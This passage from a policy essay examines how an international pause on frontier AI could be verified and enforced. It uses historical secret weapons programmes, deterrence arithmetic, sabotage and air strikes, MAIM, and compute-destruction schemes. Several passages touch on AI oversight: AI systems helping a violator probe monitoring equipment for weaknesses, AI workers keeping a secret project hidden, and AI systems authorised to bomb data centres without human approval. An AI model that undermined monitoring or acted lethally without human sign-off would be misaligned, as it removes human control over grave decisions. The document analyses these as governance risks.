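| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942 | By 1944, to the Soviet Union | 2 | More than 120,000 workers at its peak | Scientists inside it spied for Moscow |
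| Expanded bioweapons programme (Soviet Union) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Perhaps 60,000 people | A senior scientist defected |
| Nuclear weapons programme (Iraq) | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Thousands of people | Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant (Iran) | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Space for about 50,000 centrifuges | An exile group announced it |
| Fordow enrichment plant (Iran) | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges | Foreign intelligence agencies found it |
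| Reactor in eastern Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | One reactor | Israel obtained photographs from inside |

These programmes stayed hidden for a little over six years on average. If the chance of discovery were constant, it would be about 16% a year, and about 18% of projects would stay hidden for ten years. Six famous cases are too few to establish a rate, and they differ in almost every respect. But they suggest that a 30% annual chance of discovering a determined state's project is optimistic, at least without a strong inspection system.

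The size of a programme had little to do with how soon others exposed it. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret much longer than the two Iranian plants. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then built a network of supposedly civilian institutes to develop them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found its account plausible. The doubt lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and the work continued for some time after that.

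Iraq's nuclear programme shows how inspectors can visit the right place and still miss the violation. International inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings on the site. The scientists were also enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it. After the Gulf War, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Allison and Herzog describe how the discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Investigators looking for a secret AI project could make the same mistake if they assumed it would use the same kind of hardware and training as other projects.

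The builders of the Syrian reactor put an ordinary-looking building around it and avoided visible defences. Satellites could photograph the building, but it took pictures from inside to convince Israeli officials that it contained a reactor. Fordow was exposed more quickly, perhaps because foreign agencies already distrusted Iran after Natanz and were watching it closely. A country caught in one violation may therefore find the next one harder to hide.

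The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies, most of them motivated by political conviction, passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first test. Fuchs was not discovered until 1949, when British and American codebreakers matched details in old Soviet cables to his movements.

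The theft also weakened a policy similar to controlling AI chips. Britain and the United States had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, which would have made the simpler uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen design let Soviet engineers use plutonium instead, which they could make from poorer ore. An efficient training method could weaken a pause in the same way by letting a secret project succeed with fewer chips than inspectors thought it would need. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will probably matter less if progress comes mainly from adding compute, since a lagging developer that had the secrets would still lack the chips. It also notes that spies cannot easily steal a good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying.

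All of these cases are programmes that somebody found. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme since at least the 1970s, but the proof came from South Africa itself. If it had stayed silent, the programme might still be in dispute, and there may be others that nobody suspects. Concealment has therefore probably worked better than the table implies. However, intelligence agencies may also have discovered some projects early and stopped them quietly, which would bias the table the other way.

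### Would an AI project be easier to hide?

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth across a wall and have a laboratory detect traces of uranium or plutonium left years earlier. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because the owner of a forbidden training run can erase the files it leaves. Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear monitoring concentrates on the production of nuclear material, because states can assemble the weapon in small laboratories that are hard to observe. Chips are the nearest equivalent to that material in AI, but they have millions of legal users.

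The biggest change would be in the workforce. Four of the six programmes came to light partly through people with inside knowledge: the atomic spies, Pasechnik, an Iraqi defector who helped guide the inspectors, and whoever gave the exiles details of Natanz. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers would keep secrets much better, because they can't leave the building and their owner can record everything they do, question them at will and erase their memories. Other AI systems could watch the few people still on the project and predict who was likely to leak information.

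The essay is about companies that might hide an intelligence explosion from the public, but its argument about staff applies even more strongly to a state, which can also imprison people who talk. According to the essay, whistleblowers would have trouble convincing anyone, because a claim that an AI system is massively speeding up research sounds like the exaggeration people already hear from the industry. They would need to bring logs or copies of the model's work. The essay still calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely", partly because foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

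In some respects, an AI project is harder to hide than a nuclear one. A large cluster needs a constant supply of electricity, whereas Fordow's builders could put a fairly compact plant under a mountain. Other governments could count most chips before a pause began. Evidence is also easier to steal. A spy in the 1940s had to memorise or copy documents, but one employee with access to the right server might now take the project's entire code on a device the size of a fingernail. The stolen code would prove the violation more convincingly than any satellite photograph.

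A project that still needed hundreds of researchers would probably be easier to find than the Soviet bioweapons programme, because investigators could look for its chips as well as its people. A project run mostly by AI systems would be harder to find. The parties would therefore gain most from searching early, while a project still depends on people.

### Should inspectors run a project of their own?

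During a strict halt, nobody would know how far a secret project could have got. Legal research would have stopped, leaving nothing to compare it with, and the range of plausible guesses would widen every year. One response is to give a supervised international team as many chips as a secret project might have hidden, and have the team try to find out how quickly it could advance AI with them.

The results would help inspectors decide how much effort to put into the search. If the team concluded that a hidden cluster needed 11 years, a 19% annual chance of discovery would be enough to keep the cheat's chance of success below 10%. If the team finished most of the work in a year, governments would need to find hidden chips much faster, or lower the number that anyone could keep without monitoring. Companies pay people to attack their own computer systems for the same reason.

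But the team might build what the pause is meant to prevent. A researcher at MIRI sometimes thinks the proposal asks the good side to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", and sometimes sees it as ordinary security practice. He points out that the parties would hardly need a pause if an international authority could safely supervise the development of superintelligence.

The project could also help the people it was meant to catch. Its staff would learn how to get the most from a small cluster, which is what a secret team most wants to know. Each government would want its own scientists on the staff, and they would take what they learned home. The results might also be misleading, because an international team might be slower than a ruthless national one, or have better researchers.

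A safer experiment would repeat progress that has already happened. A team could start with the models and methods of 2024, use a small cluster, and measure how long it took to reach the abilities of 2026. This would show how much a shortage of chips slows research, and it would not create any new ability. The team would have to exclude researchers who already knew the answers and AI assistants trained on later work, since both would make progress look too fast. Governments could run the experiment before a pause begins to measure how much extra compute speeds up research. The danger of a secret project and the danger of an overhang both depend on that speed-up.

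Plan A has less need for a comparison project. Its parties would keep developing AI in the open, so they would know roughly what was possible at each level of compute and would usually have much better systems than any cheater. They would still be guessing about methods that work only on small clusters, because developers with plenty of chips would have little reason to look for them. If the parties wanted to test for such methods, they could limit the project to models well below the legal frontier and stop it as soon as it progressed faster than expected.

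## What consequences could deter a secret project?

Finding a secret project achieves little unless other governments then act on it. Deterrence means making an action look less attractive, and it can take two forms. Deterrence by denial makes a violation unlikely to succeed, for example because other states would wreck the project once they found it. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses outside the project, such as trade sanctions, that would outweigh what the violator gained. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis applies this distinction to AI and notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate. But denial has to make failure almost certain, because a government that expects an enormous prize may still be tempted by a project that is merely difficult.

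### How likely must punishment be?

In the version of the payoff example where trust alone could not sustain a pause, honest pausing was worth 10 and undetected cheating 12. Suppose a cheat who is caught and punished ends up with 2. If q is the chance of being caught and punished, cheating is worth 12(1 − q) + 2q on average, or 12 − 10q. This is less than the 10 from honest pausing when q is above 0.2.

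The probability q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that punishment follows. If punishment were certain, a 20% chance of detection would be nearly enough to deter a secret project. If governments punish only a quarter of the violations they detect, the chance of detection has to exceed 80%. Doubling the chance that governments punish a detected violation would deter as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it might cost far less than new satellites.

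The famous weapons programmes of the past had roughly a 16% chance of being discovered each year. At that rate, other governments would find about 85% of projects that took 11 years, so they could deter cheating by punishing about a quarter of those they found. They would find only 29% of two-year projects, so they would have to punish more than two-thirds of those they found to deter cheating.

A larger prize steeply raises the chance of punishment needed to deter a secret project. If a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 50 instead of 12, that chance must exceed 83%. No realistic system of inspections and sanctions would make punishment that likely, so the parties would have to rely on making the project fail.

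*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection to relying on denial from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that a state whose AI programme is sabotaged loses no more than one that gives up its programme voluntarily, so a state might as well try to cheat. In the example, if a failed attempt leaves a cheat with the same 10 as honest pausing, cheating is always worth a try. If a failed attempt wastes enough money and goodwill to leave the cheat with 8, denial deters cheating only if attempts fail more than half the time. A pause therefore needs at least mild punishment as well as denial.

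### From arrests to air strikes

| Response | Who can do it | How fast it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | The government where the project is | Days for an arrest, years for a conviction | Useless if that government runs the project |
| Exposure | Anyone with convincing evidence | Days | Reveals how the accuser found out |
| Loss of shared benefits | Whoever operates the shared systems | Hours | Harms hospitals and firms that did nothing wrong |
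| Sanctions | Large economies acting together | Months to years | Retaliation, and losses for the countries imposing them |
| Chip cut-off | The few countries in the chip supply chain | At once for new chips, years for old ones | Pushes the target to make its own chips |
| Resumed development | Either great power | Weeks | Ends the pause |
| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies and military hackers | Hours with access prepared, otherwise months | Uncontrolled damage and retaliation |
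| Military strikes | A few armed forces | Hours to days | War between nuclear powers |

Criminal law is the obvious tool against a company or a group of researchers acting alone, but it does little against a foreign state. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Such charges can still make travel dangerous for the people named, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes visa bans among its ordinary tools of pressure. A young scientist deciding whether to join a secret laboratory might worry about never being able to leave the country again.

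Publicly exposing a secret project takes little effort and sometimes leads to inspections. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been secretly building the Fordow enrichment plant, and inspectors visited it about a month later. But Iran kept the plant and began enriching uranium there a little over two years afterwards. A government that publishes its evidence may also lose the source of that evidence, which makes the next project harder to find.

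Cutting a violator off from shared benefits works faster than any other peaceful response, provided that the violator uses them through someone else's computers. If each party holds its own copy of an approved medical AI system, nobody can take it away. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. Losing these would matter a great deal to a small country but much less to China or the United States, which have their own AI industries.

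Sanctions against the United States or China would have to come from individual governments, because both countries can veto UN Security Council measures. They would be expensive for both sides. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China answered with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on rare-earth exports. About five weeks after the increases began, the two governments agreed to cut most of them. Each had shown that it could hurt the other but would not bear the cost for long. A government planning a secret project could reasonably expect sanctions to last months rather than years.

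Cutting off the supply of chips would target the violation more directly. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years because the supply chain is fragile. However, a secret project could keep running the chips it already has, and the United States has already carried out much of this threat against China. Restrictions that apply whether or not China cheats give it no reason to comply. The United States could regain some leverage by relaxing its export controls at the start of a pause and making clear what would lead it to reimpose them.

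The threat to resume development is the easiest to believe. In the payoff example, joining the race raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 4. The cheat would then also get 4, instead of 2, so the chance of this response must exceed 25% to deter cheating. But carrying out the threat would end the pause it was meant to protect, and any overhang would make the new race faster than the old one.

### What sanctions, sabotage and bombing have achieved

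Attempts to stop nuclear programmes provide most of the evidence on the harsher responses.

| Action | Immediate effect | Delay to the programme | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Iran, 2006–2015 | Oil exports more than halved after 2011 | Little visible delay before the 2013 talks | Expanded enrichment, then accepted limits |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates run from almost none to two years | Replaced the machines within months |
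| Israeli strike on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | Blocked one route to a bomb | Began a larger, secret programme |
| Israeli strike in eastern Syria, 2007 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild | Denied everything and cleared the site |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Estimates run from a few months to two years | Stopped cooperating with inspectors |

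When the Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, the country had a few hundred centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The most damaging sanctions, on oil and banking, came only in the last few years of that period. They helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, though the United States also made a concession by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment. North Korea, which is poorer and more isolated, tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017 despite ever tighter sanctions. Economic pressure can persuade a government that wants to trade to negotiate limits, but it takes years, and on the faster estimates a secret AI project might finish before then.

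Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. According to MIRI, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The worm also escaped and infected computers around the world, which let security researchers study it and showed other states what was possible. An attack on AI chips would have to work on more varied equipment run by several operators, and Abecassis expects that staff could limit the damage by turning off the power.

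Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the standard warning about bombing. The reactor was under international inspection and French technicians were helping to build it, so Iraq would have found it hard to make a bomb there unnoticed. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government turned to secret uranium enrichment, and the effort grew from several hundred people to several thousand. Inspectors failed to notice this programme during their visits to Tuwaitha, where Osirak had stood. Historians still argue about whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner without the raid, but there is little doubt that the outside world knew less about Iraq's activities afterwards.

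Syria reacted differently. It had only one reactor, which depended on North Korean help, and no workforce or factories that could have replaced it in secret. Israel said nothing publicly about the strike for more than ten years, which spared President Bashar al-Assad the pressure to retaliate. Civil war began in Syria less than four years after the strike.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed a number of scientists, and the United States then dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the end of the year, inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten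 bombs if enriched further. Satellite images also showed tunnelling at a site near Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow. At the end of February 2026, about eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, citing its nuclear programme among their reasons.

A country that depended on smuggled chips would be in something like Syria's position, since it could not easily replace a bombed cluster. China's position would be closer to Iran's because it makes its own chips. A trained model might also survive an attack, as Iran's uranium apparently did, because staff could have copied it to another site. A strike would therefore delay a project longest when the other parties already controlled the chip supply and could stop the violator from rebuilding.

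None of these targets belonged to a nuclear power. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet government about acting together. The Soviets showed no interest, the Americans did not strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China now has hundreds of warheads. An American president might well bomb a data centre in a small country that had refused every warning, but it is much harder to imagine a strike on one in Sichuan, and Chinese leaders know that.

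### How sure must the accuser be?

Suppose investigators examine 2,000 suspected projects, 100 (5%) of which are real. If their test flags 80% of the real projects and 10% of the others, it will flag 80 violators and 190 innocent suspects, so only about 30% of those flagged will be guilty. The investigators can require further positive results, but more violators will escape detection with each extra test.

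| Positive tests required | Violators flagged, of 100 | Innocent suspects flagged, of 1,900 | Share of flagged suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Two | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Three | 51 | 2 | 96% |

The standard of proof should therefore rise with the severity of the response. A single positive test is a good reason to ask for an inspection, which would take some of an innocent suspect's time and reveal some of its secrets, but not to launch missiles, since most of them would hit innocent targets. With three tests, governments in the earlier example could still deter cheating if they punished at least 40% of the suspects who tested positive on all three.

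These figures assume that the tests fail independently, but intelligence reports often fail together. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Several reports seemed to support this, but the case rested mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. If governments paid large rewards to whistleblowers during a pause, they would attract some people like him. They should check that each new report comes from a separate source before counting it as another test.

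False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that might be punished even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating. In the example, a 10% chance of undeserved punishment lowers the value of honesty from 10 to 9.2, so the chance of punishing a real cheat has to exceed 28% instead of 20% to deter cheating.

One way to resolve doubts about a country is to make it prove that it has no secret project. A member of the MIRI team that drafted the treaty imagines leaders who are convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks they would threaten to destroy other countries' AI infrastructure unless those countries accepted monitoring, even if the target regarded such an attack as grounds for military retaliation. He calls this "verification at gunpoint", and expects that these leaders would also spend billions on better inspections so that they rarely had to carry out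 the threat.

Iraq destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991, but it did so secretly and without keeping full records, so twelve years later it could not prove that they were gone. An innocent state could likewise be unable to prove that a suspected research project never existed, or that missing chips had burned out years before. The parties could reduce the risk of punishing an innocent state by recording the destruction of every chip from the first day of the pause, and by agreeing in advance what evidence would clear a suspect.

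### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that governments would sabotage rival projects with or without a treaty. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the system and threaten everyone. It would therefore disable the project before completion. Because every state would expect this, none would rush to gain supremacy.

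The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power can retaliate even after a surprise attack, but MAIM depends on striking first. The attacks would escalate from covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low would give the rival a chance to back down. To keep escalation from leading to war, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes putting data centres far from cities and having governments tell each other what they would not tolerate. Its clearest example of such an activity is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.

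The critics first question whether anyone would believe the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an argument he made with two RAND colleagues that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. Each government would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could lead to an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

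Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the forbidden line, which must be unavoidable for a violator, observable and clear. A line drawn at fully automated research meets none of these three conditions well. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. By the time it had clearly crossed the line, rivals might have little time to respond. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of attack will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to attack.

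The other conditions are that the attacker is able and willing to act, that the harm is large enough, and that harm would change the target's behavior at all. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. In two series of war games about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development. This is weak evidence because war games reflect their designers' beliefs, but Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran also support his view.

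Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are about the AI race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, they argue, and agreed limits and a ladder of responses would make those attacks more restrained. They deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to test the threshold. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also see value in merely delaying a project, since a state that had to bury or guard its data centres would have less to spend on research.

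*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to its point about attribution by noting that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. That is true of deterrence by denial, but unattributed sabotage is a problem for deterrence by punishment, because a government that does not know why its data centre failed cannot learn which behaviour to avoid.

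Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, breaks the theory into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone obtains superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives the theory about a 25% chance of working. The numbers are his own judgements, but they show how a theory can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is fairly plausible.

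A formal pause would fix some of MAIM's problems. Abecassis recommends drawing the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can observe years before anyone automates research. States can define such a line in a treaty and agree to inspections, which under MAIM they can only demand. A secret project during a pause might also occupy only one or a few buildings, whereas Mazarr's hundreds of sites make up a great power's whole AI industry. The project would therefore be much easier to destroy once found, although the danger of retaliation would remain.

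These proposals conflict with other precautions, however. Delaney points out that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid giving data centres the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see inside and sabotage them without missiles. But stealing models is the quickest way for a secret project to catch up, and weaker security makes theft easier. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment worth a war. Even if he is right, hidden and dispersed data centres would be the hardest for inspectors to count under a pause.

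### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a threat called mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the AI data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the other country. In case somebody found a way round the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada.

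In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, the United States and China could each seize the other's data centres, which would be hosted in Canada and Mongolia. He expects that the staff would first destroy their own chips to stop the other side from getting them. Seizing the sites would be less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on Northern Virginia, where many American data centres are now, close to the capital. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the sites, he would look for another country, and he thinks several would welcome the money and influence.

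The scheme is designed mainly for an open breach or a general collapse of the deal. It could not reach a secret project's hidden chips, so destroying legal data centres would serve only as punishment for such a project. That punishment would be extremely severe, and the country that imposed it would suffer it too.

Tom Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, thinks detection may be too slow. After the supply of chips has grown for years, an intelligence explosion at declared sites might take days, and a violator would interfere with the monitoring equipment before starting one. It could also send its models and methods elsewhere during the explosion, so even a successful attack on the data centres would leave it ahead in the race to rebuild. Millions of expert-level AI systems might help it search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that all such systems should refuse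 this work, but concedes that the people who strengthen the equipment also need to study its weaknesses.

Destroying a violator's data centres might also be slow, because the violator could secretly disable the shut-off codes, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore ban each power's armed forces from going near the countries that host its data centres. The arrangement becomes more complicated once a third power can run a fast intelligence explosion. If Europe placed some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop Europe by itself and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest.

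He worries most about whether a country would be willing to punish a violation. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. If the United States broke the deal, China would have the same reason not to destroy American data centres, since it would then lose its own. That loss would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the American project would still be disputed. China would also have to destroy robots and chip factories, because they could quickly replace the data centres. Plan A would therefore put these within the rival's reach as well, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy.

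The threat would weaken over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying it out would do a government 30 units of harm and prevent a disaster that would do 100. The government should act if it thinks the disaster is more than 30% likely. If its economy comes to depend so heavily on AI that the harm from acting rises to 60, it should act only if it thinks the disaster is more than 60% likely. The threat would therefore be least believable in the years when a broken pause would be most dangerous.

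Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and would grow, but he wants them to be large, because if they were small, governments would threaten to destroy data centres over tariffs. His example is a Chinese company working on AI systems that learn continually on the job, which might undo existing safety methods. Because research is public, Americans would notice at once, and if Chinese regulators refused to act, Washington could try tariffs or other diplomatic pressure. It would destroy data centres only over something much more frightening, so the most alarming projects would be the least likely to go ahead.

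This works if governments judge the danger correctly. Rivals who were merely uneasy would probably not act, as in Kokotajlo's story of the new American president, though he thinks the risk in such a case would be lower than in today's race. A government could also misjudge which case it was in. It would have to decide within days, on disputed technical evidence, whether to wreck its own economy, and every adviser with a stake in that economy would have a reason to accept the rival's safety argument.

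To remove that hesitation, Davidson raises the idea of having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make punishment nearly certain, as the deterrence calculation requires, but it would leave no time for a second or third test. In the earlier example, a system that acted on one positive result would be wrong 70% of the time. The AI systems would need to be far more accurate than that, and both governments would have to trust them with a decision they did not trust each other or themselves to make.

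Davidson's preferred alternative, a limit on chips, would make deterrence easier, and Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres. A violation would then take longer to become decisive, so governments would have time to demand an inspection, publish what they found and cut off the violator's supplies before anyone had to consider bombing. A rival is most likely to believe threats of these measures short of force.

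## What do other countries change once a pause lasts more than a year?

The United States and China can maintain a six-month pause by themselves, because no other country is close enough to overtake them in that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer would then be as far from superintelligence as the leaders were when they stopped. But the United States and China would be holding back while it moved ahead, so each would have a reason to leave the pause even if it trusted the other completely.

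### How far behind are third countries?

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, while the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. European developers are further behind. One conversion of test scores into dates puts the French company Mistral less than five months behind the frontier in July 2024 and almost 18 months behind in February 2026.

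Third countries can use much better models than they can make. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Since January 2026 the best of these models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But in Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). American companies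 have since released stronger models.

A country that downloaded such a model before a pause would keep it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The owner of a copy could use it to write code, produce training data and help with AI research, but would still lack the chips for a larger model and the experience of building one. New open models might also stop appearing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reported in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be withholding their best models, though Moonshot's announcement two months later shows that not all of them were.

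Chips are more concentrated than models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Using a dataset of AI supercomputers, it estimates that the other six G7 members have 79,000 H100-equivalents combined, about 7% of the American total.

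Talent is spread much more widely. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from a third country or work in one. Many of those 87 live in the United States, so the figure includes people who might go home as well as those already there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. A pause that left researchers in California without interesting work would give them another reason to leave.

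### What each group of countries could contribute

| Countries | What they could add to a project outside the pause | What might persuade them to join |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Compensation for lost sales, and military protection |
| The Gulf states | Money, energy and fast construction | Permission to host approved data centres |
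| Britain, France, Canada, Israel, India | Experienced researchers | Access to the best approved systems, and a vote |
| Russia, North Korea, Iran | A government willing to defy both great powers | Relief from existing sanctions, if anything |

None of these groups has everything it needs, so the greatest danger to a pause is that several of them combine. Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster it runs on from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They think no single bridge power could keep paying such sums, but a group might. The European Union alone plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

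The proposal aims for independence, because a country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it at any time. If the United States and China paused, however, the frontier would stop advancing and the partnership would be much more likely to reach it. A pause negotiated without the partnership's members could make this defensive project the main threat to the agreement.

The Gulf states could supply the data centres. Research by the Carnegie Endowment found that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would, so investors value governments that approve construction quickly. CNAS (2025) warned that non-democratic countries with capital, energy and flexible rules could eventually have more AI compute than the United States unless Washington insisted on safeguards. American and Emirati companies have announced a campus in Abu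 Dhabi that could grow to five gigawatts, enough to power about 3.5 million H100s. For now the chips in such data centres are American, which gives Washington considerable influence over how their owners use them.

Taiwan is the most awkward case. Friedman criticizes Plan A for treating it as a peripheral complication, although no pause could control new chips without it. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would probably refuse to sign a treaty alongside the Taiwanese government. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids this problem by inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States and does not treat Taiwan as a state. A similar arrangement could put cameras in Taiwanese chip factories, but the two leading parties might still go to war over the island.

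### How fast does a dangerous training run get cheaper?

Third countries become a greater threat to a pause as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The leading training run in 2026 is projected to cost roughly $1 billion. If a dangerous run costs $1 billion when the pause begins, and the cost falls threefold a year, as the draft treaty assumes, the same run would cost about $330 million after one year, $37 million after three and $4 million after five.

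Current estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study. A researcher at Epoch AI who also counted the later stages of training guesses about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The last column of the table assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so $1 billion would rent about 57,000 of them for a year.

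| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | H100s needed for a year-long run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $670 million | $300 million | $130 million | 7,500 |
| Twofold | $500 million | $125 million | $31 million | 1,800 |
| Threefold | $330 million | $37 million | $4 million | 235 |
| Sixfold | $170 million | $5 million | $130,000 | 7 |
| Tenfold | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 | Fewer than 1 |

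If the cost of a training run fell 1.5-fold a year, a country outside the pause would still need a fairly conspicuous cluster after five years, but if it fell threefold a year, the country could use a few racks in an office building. A higher starting cost would delay this only briefly, since at the threefold rate a $6.6 billion run would cost less than $1 billion within two years.

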